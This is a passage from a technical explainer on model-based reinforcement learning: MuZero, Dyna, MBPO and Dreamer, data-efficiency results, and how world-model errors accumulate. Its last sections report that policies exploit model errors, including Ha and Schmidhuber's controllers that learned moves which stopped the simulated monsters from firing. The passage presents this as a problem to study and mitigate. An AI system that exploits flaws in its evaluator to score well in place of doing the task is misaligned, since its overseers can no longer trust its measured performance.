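When the simulation reaches an action that has no node yet, the expansion stage begins. The model predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction network supplies a policy and a value v for the new node. In the backup stage, the program works back towards the root and updates the average at each action with the discounted rewards along the path plus the discounted v. If the new node lies n steps further on, the return is:

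G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

After the last simulation, MuZero chooses a move based on how many times the search visited each one. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games, which takes about 0.1 seconds, and 50 in Atari games.

Longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, searching with MuZero's learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, for searches of up to 10 seconds. In Atari, performance rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model. Once trained, MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network.

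Much of the benefit of search comes during training, when its results serve as targets for the policy network. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network on the game Ms. Pacman with a standard model-free method instead, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. MuZero learned an effective policy even with 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 possible actions.

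### Dyna and MBPO

Sutton's Dyna is the simplest way to practise. In a common version, the agent keeps a table Q(s, a) of the return it expects after taking action a in state s. After each real step, it:

1. updates the table from what happened;
2. records the outcome in its model;
3. picks a state and action it has tried before, takes the predicted outcome from the model, and updates the table as if the step had been real;
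4. repeats the third step n times before acting again.

Both kinds of step use the same update, where α is a learning rate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Imagined steps let an agent pass the value of a reward back to earlier states with less real experience. If the two-path robot learns without a model, its first trip to the goal along the inner path gives a value only to the last square, because the robot updated the earlier squares before it received any reward. Each further crossing gives a value to one more square, so the start gains one only on the eighth. With Dyna, the robot can give all eight squares a value after a single crossing by replaying the steps in its model.

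MBPO (model-based policy optimization) extends this idea to neural networks and longer imagined sequences. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes Dyna as the special case of MBPO with sequences of length 1. The agent stores every real step in one dataset and uses it to train an ensemble much like the one in PETS. After each real step, it draws many stored states at random and, from each, follows its current policy through the model for k steps. A randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicts each step. The agent stores these short imagined sequences in a second dataset and trains its policy on them with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that rewards a policy for high returns and varied actions.

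With branching, a task may last 1,000 steps, but the model never has to predict more than k of them in a row, because a branch can start from any state the agent has really reached. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that the stored states are used both to train the model and to start the branches. The branches therefore begin where the model has data. The branches also show the results of the current policy, whereas much of the stored data comes from older policies.

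On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues got the best results by gradually lengthening the branches from 1 step to 15. Single-step branches kept much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced a worse policy, and at 500 steps accumulated errors prevented effective learning.

Learning from fewer real steps requires more computation. MBPO updates its policy 20 to 40 times per real step, more than model-free methods can usually manage without becoming unstable. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that MBPO makes 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC, and that its many model rollouts also slow training. It proposes single-step rollouts, with starting points chosen for variety instead of at random.

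### Dreamer's actor and critic

Dreamer agents use the world model's predictions to train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return the actor can expect from each latent state. In DreamerV3, each predicted sequence starts from the latent state of a recorded image. The actor chooses actions, and the model predicts their results for 16 steps. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples actions from the actor without planning.

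A 16-step rollout often ends before any reward arrives, so the critic has to estimate what comes later. The λ-return combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates. If rₜ is the reward for the step from state t to state t + 1, the standard recursion is:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

The value vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state. The flag cₜ is 1 if the run continues and 0 if it has ended. At the end of the rollout, R is the critic's estimate. λ sets the balance between predicted rewards and the critic's estimates. At λ = 0, each target uses one predicted reward and then the critic's estimate, while at λ = 1 it uses all the predicted rewards and the critic's estimate only for what follows the rollout.

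Suppose the robot imagines the last three steps of the inner path. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the run ends at the goal. The critic has had little training and estimates the second state at 0.2 and the third at 0.5. The calculation runs backwards. No value follows the third step, so R₃ = 1. With λ = 0.5:

R₂ = 0 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.713

R₁ = 0 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.713) = 0.433

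| λ | R₃ | R₂ | R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.190 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.713 | 0.433 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.903 |

The correct value of the first state is 0.903, so a high λ is better here. On the edge path, a high λ would make the targets vary much more, because each rollout would end in either the full reward or a fall. A high λ also makes the targets depend more on the model's predictions several steps ahead.

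The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns from the difference between the return and the critic's estimate. If the critic estimates 0.1 for the first state, a return of 0.433 is better than expected, and training makes the actions that led to it more likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying alternatives. DreamerV3's critic predicts a full distribution of returns, so it can represent the edge path's two outcomes separately. The actor's training uses only the mean, so the actor is indifferent between the paths, like any other agent that maximises expected return.

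Dreamer 4 makes several changes because it learns from recordings. Hafner and colleagues first train the world model on video. They then train it to predict the players' actions and the rewards for a given task, which produces a policy that imitates the players. The policy practises in the model only in the last phase, while the model stays fixed. A KL term keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitator. The policy update uses only the sign of the difference between the return and the value estimate, so tasks with large and small rewards count equally. A fall with a penalty of 100 would have the same weight in this update as a step whose return was slightly below the estimate, though the size of the penalty would still affect the value estimates.

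### Computation, horizon and new goals

| | Model use per decision | How far it looks ahead | After a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy planning | 120 to 30,000 imagined sequences in the examples above | Often 0.5 to 2 seconds | Uses the new score at the next decision |
| MuZero's tree search | 50 or 800 simulations | The depth of the tree, plus a learned value | Needs new reward, value and policy predictions |
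| MBPO and Dreamer | None | 1 to 16 imagined steps in training in the examples above, plus a learned value | Needs more practice in the model |

Planning takes a lot of computation when the model generates video. At Dreamer 4's speed on one graphics processor, a search over 4,500 sequences of 8 frames would take 28 minutes. Generating many sequences at once would shorten the search, but a robot that acts several times a second would need many processors. An agent with a trained policy uses the model only during training, when a delay does no harm. The recent planners above mostly predict compact latents or particles instead of full video, so each imagined step takes less computation.

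Planning has an advantage over a trained policy when goals change often. If the designers introduce a penalty for falling, a planner whose model predicts falls and whose horizon covers both paths switches to the inner path at its next decision. A trained policy keeps its old behaviour until it is retrained with the new reward. Retraining requires no real falls, but someone has to notice that it is needed. Planners that use a learned value at the end of the horizon have a similar problem, because that value still reflects the old goal.

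Designers can train one policy for several goals in advance. Dreamer 4's policy takes the current task as an input and is trained on 20 Minecraft tasks, so it can switch between collecting wood and making a pickaxe without retraining. A task outside that list would require new training.

### What recent agents use

Most robot systems that follow written instructions use neither approach. They are vision-language-action models, which, according to Li and colleagues, mostly predict actions directly from images and text. Among robots that do use a world model, both approaches are in current use. *DexLatentWorld* and *Visuo-Tactile World Models* plan with the cross-entropy method, so users can specify a new task as a geometric target or an image of the desired result.

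Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, train policies entirely in a learned model and then run them on real robots. Their method uses two models. A large video model, which for the harder tasks is similar to Dreamer 4's, generates the imagined frames. A small latent model like DreamerV3's estimates how a slight change in each action would change the return, so the policy can improve without trying many random variations. Calculating these derivatives through the large model would have required 128 processors for the 128 parallel rollouts, while using the small model required only one and was 25 times as fast.

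In ten attempts at each task, their policies pushed a T-shaped block into place nine times and had a humanoid robot lift a box eight times. Policies trained with PPO, a standard model-free method, in the same video model succeeded once on each task. Imitating human demonstrations worked seven times out of ten on the box, and ten attempts are too few to be sure that their policies do better than imitation on that task.

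Game agents also use both approaches. Dreamer 4 trains its policy by practising inside the model, while MuZero and its successors search with the model and train a policy on the search results. For continuous control, TD-MPC2 searches a few steps ahead, adds a learned estimate of the rewards after that, and takes some of its candidate actions from a trained policy.

Li and colleagues' 2026 robot system searches over the random noise fed to a video generator instead of over raw actions. Before acting, it generates several futures from different noise samples, predicts the return of each, and shifts the noise towards the samples with the highest predicted returns. It repeats this over several rounds, much like the cross-entropy method, and then turns the result into robot actions. Because the generator has learned from recordings of successful behaviour, most of its futures should be feasible,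 which avoids much of the waste in sampling raw actions. The planner then relies on the generator to rule out impossible futures and on the return predictor to rank the rest.

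## How much real experience a learned model saves

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is higher when an agent needs fewer real steps to reach a given level of performance. A learned model improves it only if the agent learns more from each recorded step than a model-free agent would. In theory, the saving ranges from nothing to an exponential factor, depending on the problem. The savings measured in experiments also vary widely, and depend heavily on which model-free agent the researchers compare against.

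### What theory predicts

The two-path robot from the earlier example shows both extremes of how much experience a model can save. The model saves almost nothing on a path the robot keeps crossing. After 100 crossings by the edge, a robot that averaged its returns was still off by about 0.03 in its estimate of the path's value. A robot with a model can pool the roughly 371 separate steps in those crossings to estimate the risk of a single step. That estimate is typically off by 1.1 percentage points, which makes the calculated value of the path wrong by about 0.03 as well.

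The saving comes when the task changes. In the earlier example, the model-based robot can use the 371 recorded steps to estimate the value of the new six-step route to within about 0.04, while the other robot has no estimate until it starts crossing. A recorded step is useful for any later goal because it shows how the environment behaves, while a recorded return applies only to the goal and policy that produced it.

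In some problems, a model saves steps even for a single goal. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied a standard problem in control engineering:

- Next state: x′ = Ax + Bu + noise
- Cost of a step: xᵀQx + uᵀRu

Here x is a list of numbers describing the state, u is the control input, and A and B are unknown matrices. The model-based method fits A and B to recorded steps and then calculates as if the fit were exact. For estimating the value of a given controller, Tu and Recht compared it with least-squares temporal difference learning, a model-free method that fits the value function directly to recorded states and costs. They proved that the model-free method can need more samples by a factor of at least the number of state dimensions. For finding a good controller, they compared the model-based method with policy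 gradient, which varies the controller and observes how the total cost changes. On a family of simple examples, policy gradient needed more samples by several factors of the state and input dimensions. Roughly, each step in a system with 20 state variables gives the model 20 numbers to learn from, while a learner that uses only costs gets one. The proofs assume large amounts of data and a linear environment.

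The gap between model-based and model-free methods can be exponential when the environment consists of loosely connected parts. Suppose a machine has 20 switches, and each switch's next position depends only on its own position and one neighbour's. The machine has about a million possible states, but for each action a model needs only 4 probabilities per switch, or 80 in all. The value of a state may depend on all 20 switches together, so a table of values may need a separate entry for every state. Sun, Jiang and colleagues proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018) that a general class of model-free methods needs exponentially more samples than their model-based algorithm on some problems of this type. Their algorithm has to know which parts influence which, and the result covers only the number of samples, not the amount of computation.

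Without such structure, the advantage mostly disappears. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, analysed problems small enough to store in a table, with S states, A actions and runs of H steps. They measured regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with always acting optimally. Over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors:

- Their model-free method: regret of at most about √(H³SAT)
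- The best any method can guarantee: about √(H²SAT)

The difference is a factor of √H, or 2.8 for runs of 8 steps, and it does not grow with the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020) later removed it for large T with another model-free algorithm. Learning a model doesn't take far more data than learning a table of action values, even though a complete model has S²A transition probabilities and the table has only SA entries. This is because an agent can find a good policy without estimating every probability accurately.

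A learned model should save the most real experience when the environment's rules are simpler than the values they lead to. Physics and many games seem to be like this, but a neural network still has to learn the rules.

### Two hours of Atari

Much of the experimental evidence comes from Atari 100k, a test on 26 video games. An agent may take 100,000 actions in each game, which amounts to about two hours of play. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, note that the selection leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory. To compare scores across games, researchers normalise them:

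score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches an average human who has had a similar amount of time with the game.

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced the test in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, along with SimPLe, an agent that learned to predict the next frames of the game and trained its policy on the predicted video. Its median score was only about 14%, but the model-free agents of the time needed many times more steps to do as well in most games.

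Those agents were a weak comparison because their designers had tuned them for budgets of millions of steps. In *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?*, Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) made Rainbow, an existing model-free agent, train more often on the steps it had already stored. This version of Rainbow did better overall than SimPLe with the same 100,000 steps.

They argued that a store of past experience is a kind of model. An agent can look up a state and an action in it and get back the reward and next state that followed. As in planning, the agent can also improve its policy by spending more computation on the store, without taking new steps. The robot in the earlier Dyna example could have replayed its recorded crossing instead of using its model, with the same result.

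Replay reuses recorded experience, which is exact, whereas a learned model can be wrong. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore expected replay to do at least as well as a model used only to generate steps from states the agent has already visited. A learned model is more useful for predicting the result of an action the agent has not tried, or for planning ahead from its current situation.

Model-based agents gained a clearer lead when they used search. Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, adapted MuZero to small budgets. Their agent, EfficientZero, adds a consistency loss like TD-MPC2's, so the model can learn even when there is no reward. It reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, extended the method to robot control. Their agent recomputes the value of old states by searching with the current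 model, so it relies less on returns from outdated policies. They report better results than DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks with budgets of 50,000 to 200,000 steps. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on Atari 100k.

The strongest challenge comes from BBF, a model-free agent introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). It uses a much larger network than earlier agents, trains on each stored step many times and periodically resets part of the network to prevent overfitting. BBF scored above the human level in 12 of the 26 games, compared with 14 for EfficientZero.

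| Agent | How it uses a model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | Tree search | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | No planning or imagined steps | 225% | 92% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Practice on imagined steps | 125% | 49% |
| STORM (2023) | Practice on imagined steps | 127% | 58% |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Practice on imagined steps | 146% | 37% |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | Practice on imagined steps | 157% | 71% |

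The BBF figures come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), and the last four rows from *DyMoDreamer* (2025). BBF scores well above the agents that practise on imagined steps. Only EfficientZero has a higher median, but it is hard to compare with the others because, as Hafner and colleagues point out, it resets game levels early to collect more varied data.

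Mean scores can mislead because a few easy games dominate them. In Breakout, a human scores 30.5 points, random play scores 1.7 and EfficientZero scores 414.1, a normalised score of about 1,430%. That one game adds 55 percentage points to EfficientZero's mean. In Alien, BBF reaches only 14% of the human level. DIAMOND's mean is well above 100%, but it scores 37% or less in half the games.

Small differences in the table also mean little. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reran STORM's official code and got a mean of 114% instead of 127%. That 13-point difference is larger than the difference between STORM and DreamerV3.

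More recent model-free agents have remained competitive. Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF into an ensemble that averages their value estimates. This raised the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, from 0.84 for a single BBF to 0.96. Both used less training per step than BBF's best published version, which scored 1.045. Simpler model-free agents still score below DreamerV3. In *NASDAQ* (2026), two of them reach means of 91% and 93%, compared with 125% for DreamerV3. With 25 times as many steps, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports 374% for DreamerV3, 254% for its own agent and 108% for Rainbow.

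BBF is only partly a counterexample to the value of learning a model. As Feigenbaum and colleagues explain, it also trains its network to predict the latent states that will follow its actions, although it never uses those predictions to plan or practise. Hafner and colleagues similarly found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on training the model's representation to predict rewards and values. Some of a world model's benefit may therefore come from better representations of the current situation, which an agent can get without using the model to plan or practise.

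A model also cannot compensate for the agent never having seen a reward. In Freeway, the player scores only after crossing an entire road, and random play almost never gets that far. DreamerV3 and STORM both scored 0, compared with 25.5 for BBF and 30 for a human.

### Robots that learn in the real world

Data efficiency matters more on physical robots than in Atari games, where frames take almost no effort to generate. Two projects from 2022 trained the same type of four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, without a simulator. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues used a Dreamer agent. The robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. When the researchers then began pushing it, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up. In the same amount of training time, the model-free method SAC learned to roll over but not to walk.

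In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained an A1 robot to walk in about 20 minutes with a model-free method closely related to SAC. They made many more updates per real step and regularised the value network to keep the extra training stable. Their result doesn't show that model-free learning is three times as fast as *DayDreamer*, which took about an hour, because *DayDreamer*'s robot also had to learn to roll over and stand up. It does suggest that SAC failed in *DayDreamer* more because of its settings than because it lacked a model.

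More recently, *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same robot and tasks. It added a world model to HIL-SERL, a model-free method in which a person can step in and correct the robot during training. The experiment used a robot arm with two cameras on five tasks, each starting from 20 human demonstrations.

WorldSample slightly varies sequences of actions that the robot has carried out. A video model predicts what the cameras would have shown, and a separate reward model estimates whether the attempt would have succeeded. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and generated steps, with at most 30% generated, and fewer while the policy is still uncertain. WorldSample also balances generated successes against generated failures to keep the value estimates from becoming too optimistic.

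| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, WorldSample | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, WorldSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster button | 84% | 95% | 30 | 24 |
| Inserting a block | 63% | 95% | 60 | 30 |
| Sorting | 66% | 95% | 75 | 50 |
| Picking and placing | 55% | 84% | 110 | 100 |
| Moving a ring between pillars | 10% | 42% | 140 | 120 |

Xue and colleagues report 95% success with 50% fewer real interaction steps on insertion and 33% fewer on sorting. Training time fell by the same percentages. The number of training steps, which they treat as a measure of computation, fell further, from 40,000 to 10,000 on insertion and from 52,000 to 20,000 on sorting. On the two hardest tasks, the model reduced training time by only 9% and 14%, although the policies became much more successful.

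Much of the saving comes from using the generated steps carefully. On the insertion task, training without the two controls took 69 minutes, longer than HIL-SERL without a model, although the policy still reached 86% success. The video model also needed the robot's own experience. Its predictions had a PSNR of only 10.3 decibels when it was trained on the demonstrations alone, and 29.7 decibels when the robot's attempts were added, probably because the attempts included failures and recoveries that the demonstrations lacked.

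### When imagined steps make learning worse

MBPO, which adds short imagined rollouts to SAC, became known for its results on OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) tested whether its advantage holds in the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and uses the same physics engine. They first confirmed that MBPO learned faster than SAC on six Gym tasks. With the same settings on 15 DeepMind Control tasks, MBPO often did worse than SAC, and on some it never improved on the random policy it started with. They count six such failures in their first paper and seven in their follow-up.

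SAC learned on those tasks with identical settings, so the imagined steps must have caused the failures. ALM, a second agent that practises in a latent model and builds on a different model-free method, failed in the same way. On one of the tasks, getting a simulated humanoid to stand, even a small share of imagined steps severely reduced performance. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tried larger models, different learning rates and more frequent retraining. Some of these changes made the model more accurate, but the policy still didn't improve.

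They then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every imagined step was correct. MBPO learned on tasks where it had failed before, but on four of the six tasks it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. This fits van Hasselt and colleagues' argument, since single steps from stored states add little to what replay already provides.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first concluded that the gap was fundamental. Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), traces most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model.

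The first is a mismatch of scale between the next state and the reward, which MBPO trains one network to predict. If a joint's speed typically varies by 10 units and the reward by 0.1, a 10% error in the speed adds 10,000 times as much to a squared-error loss as a 10% error in the reward. Training therefore does little to correct errors in the predicted reward. On the humanoid task, the network predicted rewards near zero even where the real ones were much higher. Imagined steps made up 95% of MBPO's training data, so these false rewards outweighed the real ones, and the agent learned to assign a low value to all its actions.

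The second is residual prediction, in which the model predicts the change in state instead of the next state. PILCO and PETS also do this, and it works well when states change slowly. But on the humanoid task, it made the model's predicted variance much larger, so the imagined steps became unreliable.

The repair rescales rewards and states separately before training and has the model predict the next state directly. Each change achieved little alone, but together they let MBPO outperform SAC on five of the seven tasks it had failed, without losing its advantage in Gym. The other two tasks involve a one-legged hopping robot with a contact sensor, whose signal changes abruptly when the foot touches the ground. MBPO's networks predict a bell curve, which can't represent such an abrupt change well. Removing the sensor let the repaired method match SAC on standing but not on hopping.

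Discarding imagined steps when the ensemble's members disagree is a common safeguard, but it may not be enough without this repair. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two variants of MBPO that use the safeguard, one of which also lowers the predicted reward of uncertain steps. Both failed on the humanoid task until they received the same repair, because all the members shared the same error and so their disagreement did not reveal it.

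These experiments show that a model can make an agent need more real steps, not fewer, for reasons that did not show up for years in a popular set of tests. They do not discredit every agent that learns from imagined steps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil themselves describe DreamerV3 as having state-of-the-art data efficiency on DeepMind Control.

### What the counts leave out

Learning from less real data usually takes more computation. MBPO, for example, updates its policy many times per real step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that one of their comparisons would have taken more than 100 days on a graphics processor with the original MBPO code, and it took about four days with their faster version. Model-free methods can also need more computation to save data. Feigenbaum and colleagues' model-free ensemble takes about eight times as much as a single BBF.

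Designers can choose how much computation to use in place of real steps. In two test environments, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 needed fewer real steps when they made the network larger or trained it more often on stored data. On Atari 100k, it trains on each collected step 128 times, compared with 32 times in the standard Atari test. One Atari 100k run still takes only about 0.1 days on a single processor, because there is so little data. Using more computation makes sense for a robot that needs human supervision, but in a game that runs thousands of times faster than real time, playing more may take less computation than training more on each step.

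The counts also exclude the experience that designers use to tune an agent. If a team tried 20 versions of an agent on all 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps per game, it would use 52 million steps before reporting its result. An agent that works with the same settings in many environments needs less experience for tuning. DreamerV3 largely keeps the same settings, although Hafner and colleagues adjust the amount of training per step to each benchmark's budget.

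The count of real experience also leaves out pretraining. WorldSample starts from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video model trained on a large collection of recordings. The robot's 30 minutes include neither those recordings nor the 20 demonstrations, though HIL-SERL had the same demonstrations. The robot's owner does need less time on the robot if someone else has already done the pretraining, but the 30 minutes are a weaker guide to how much experience an agent needs in total.

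Finally, a step count doesn't distinguish harmless steps from dangerous ones. The intervention rate in WorldSample, which is the share of each attempt in which a person had to correct the robot, gives some indication of the difference. On the insertion task, the rate was 24% with the model and 27% without it. If those rates held throughout training, a person spent about 7 minutes correcting the robot with the model and 16 without it. Almost all the reduction came from the shorter training, since the robot needed correction nearly as often while it was running.

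## How prediction errors grow and how policies exploit them

A world model's errors cause two separate problems. Errors accumulate over any long rollout, even one that follows a random policy, because each imagined step starts from the previous step's prediction, including its errors. Policies can also exploit errors, even in a single step, because training favours actions that score well in the model, even when the high score comes from a mistake.

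### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002, limits how far a model's errors can distort the value of a policy. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof that assumes every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This number, called the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

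We measure the model's one-step error with ε, the largest error in a predicted reward, and δ, the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states. If a model predicts no risk on the edge path, where the true risk is 5%, its δ there is 0.05.

Let V be the true value of a policy and V̂ its value in the model. Each equals the next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

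- V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)
- V̂(s) = R̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first splits the error into three parts:

V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ Σ (P − P̂)V + γ Σ P̂(V − V̂)

The reward error is at most ε. The middle part is at most γδ/(1 − γ), because the model misplaces at most δ of the probability and values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). The last part is the error already present at the next state. If Δ is the largest error at any state, this part is at most γΔ. Therefore:

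Δ ≤ ε + γδ/(1 − γ) + γΔ

Δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon appears squared in the transition term because the model can get the transition probabilities wrong at every step, and each mistake can affect all later rewards. With a discount of 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps and the lemma multiplies δ by 90. With a discount of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the multiplier is 9,900. Reward errors are multiplied by only 10 and 100 in these two cases, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats them as less serious.

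### Why the bound is often loose

The lemma adds up the misplaced probability as if it had no limit. With a δ of 1%, the total would reach 200% after 200 steps, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the true and predicted futures still share. At least 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least 13% remains after 200 steps. This gives a smaller bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

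The table compares the two bounds when the model predicts rewards perfectly.

| One-step error δ | Discount γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83 |

The lemma's limit of 495 is useless because the value cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr prove that the smaller bound is the best possible under these assumptions, using an environment where the agent stays in one state forever, receiving a reward of 1 at each step, and a second state gives no reward. If the model wrongly predicts a chance δ of slipping from the first state to the second at each step, its error exactly equals the bound. This mistake has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from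 γ to γ(1 − δ), just as the risk of falling acted like extra discounting on the edge path.

In most environments, the error is smaller than these bounds allow. For a robot whose model misses the 5% risk, with a discount of 0.95, the lemma allows an error of 19 and the smaller bound allows 9.7. The actual error in the edge path's value is 0.857 − 0.698, or about 0.16, because a crossing lasts only four steps and earns a reward only once.

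Errors also grow at different rates in different environments. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses this growth using Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the difference between two inputs. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 millimetre to the robot's position. If the constant is 0.9, existing errors shrink by at least 10% per step and the total stays below 10 millimetres. If it is 1.1, the total can reach 32 millimetres after 15 steps and more than a metre after 50. Timor and colleagues therefore recommend representations in which the learned dynamics, reward and policy all change smoothly. This is hard to achieve at the edge of a platform, where a centimetre's difference in position can determine whether the robot falls.

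### Short rollouts from real states

Errors accumulate less over a short rollout. With a δ of 1%, the true and predicted futures still share at least 95% of their probability after 5 steps, but after 1,000 steps the guaranteed overlap is close to zero. MBPO's branches start from states that the agent has reached in the real environment, so they begin with no accumulated error. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Janner and colleagues and others use short rollouts, often of fewer than 10 steps, because of the squared horizon.

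When a short rollout ends, a learned value function has to estimate the remaining rewards, and if it was trained on imagined steps, it can contain the model's errors too. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes planning, where a wrong prediction affects the immediate choice of action, from learning in imagination, where the error spreads through updates to the policy and the value function. Short rollouts therefore limit the error in each training target but don't stop errors in one target from carrying over to others.

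*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Horizon Imagination, a method that generates several future observations in parallel so that longer rollouts take less computation. But the model's accuracy still limits how long a useful rollout can be.

### How optimisation finds favourable errors

The two-path robot has a 36% chance of taking 20 edge steps without a fall. If it does, its table records the risk of falling as zero, so it values the edge path at 0.857 and the inner path at 0.698. It then takes the edge path, with an 18.5% chance of falling on each crossing.

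Without a penalty for falling, the two paths have the same true value, so this mistake causes falls but doesn't lower the robot's expected return. With a penalty of 1, the edge path's true value is 0.526, but the model still estimates it at 0.857 because it predicts no falls.

An error in the other direction would have done less harm. If the robot had fallen twice in its 20 steps, the model's estimate of the risk would have been 10%, and its estimate of the edge path's value would have been 0.563 without the penalty. The robot would have taken the inner path and stayed on the platform. Because the robot takes the edge path when errors make it look better and avoids it when they make it look worse, the plan it chooses tends to be overvalued even if the model's errors average zero.

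This tendency gets stronger with more options. If the platform had ten separate edge paths, each with a 5% risk per step and 20 recorded steps, at least one would look perfectly safe 99% of the time. A planner that samples thousands of action sequences has many more chances to find one that the model overrates.

Random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones. Timor and colleagues show that zero-mean reward noise leaves the updates of REINFORCE, a basic policy-training method, correct on average. The noise adds variance, but more rollouts reduce it. A systematic error doesn't average out, because it recurs every time the policy returns to the same situation.

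*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true environment ranks them the other way round. The robot's model meets this definition if there is a penalty for falling. Without the penalty, the two paths tie, so the model does not reverse their ranking.

The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable when an agent can make small adjustments to its action probabilities. An adjustment can raise a policy's value in the model while lowering its true value, so the model and the environment rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. This can be ruled out only if the model and the environment rank all policies identically, apart from trivial cases in which every policy has the same value. The result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and it still holds if the agent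 considers only nearly optimal policies.

Because the theorem covers reversals of any size, including ones too small to matter, the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can look while keeping them below a chosen margin m. A reversal larger than m means that the model and the environment each prefer a different policy by more than m. No such reversal can occur if the effective horizon is at most:

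H = [1 + m + √((1 − m)² + 4m/δ)] / 2

If the margin is 1, which is the maximum reward for a single step, a δ of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires reducing δ to 0.01%, so a horizon about ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

### A game agent that prevented fireballs

A well-known example of model exploitation comes from the fireball-dodging game. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, report that early controllers learned movements that, in some runs, kept the model's monsters from shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a particular way. The controller also received the model's hidden state as an input, which made such tricks easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the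 Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this problem by making their model more random. The model predicts several possible next frames, each with a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it samples from them. At a low temperature it almost always picks the most likely frame, and raising the temperature makes unlikely frames more common. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the actual game. Scores are time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100, with standard deviations.

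| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
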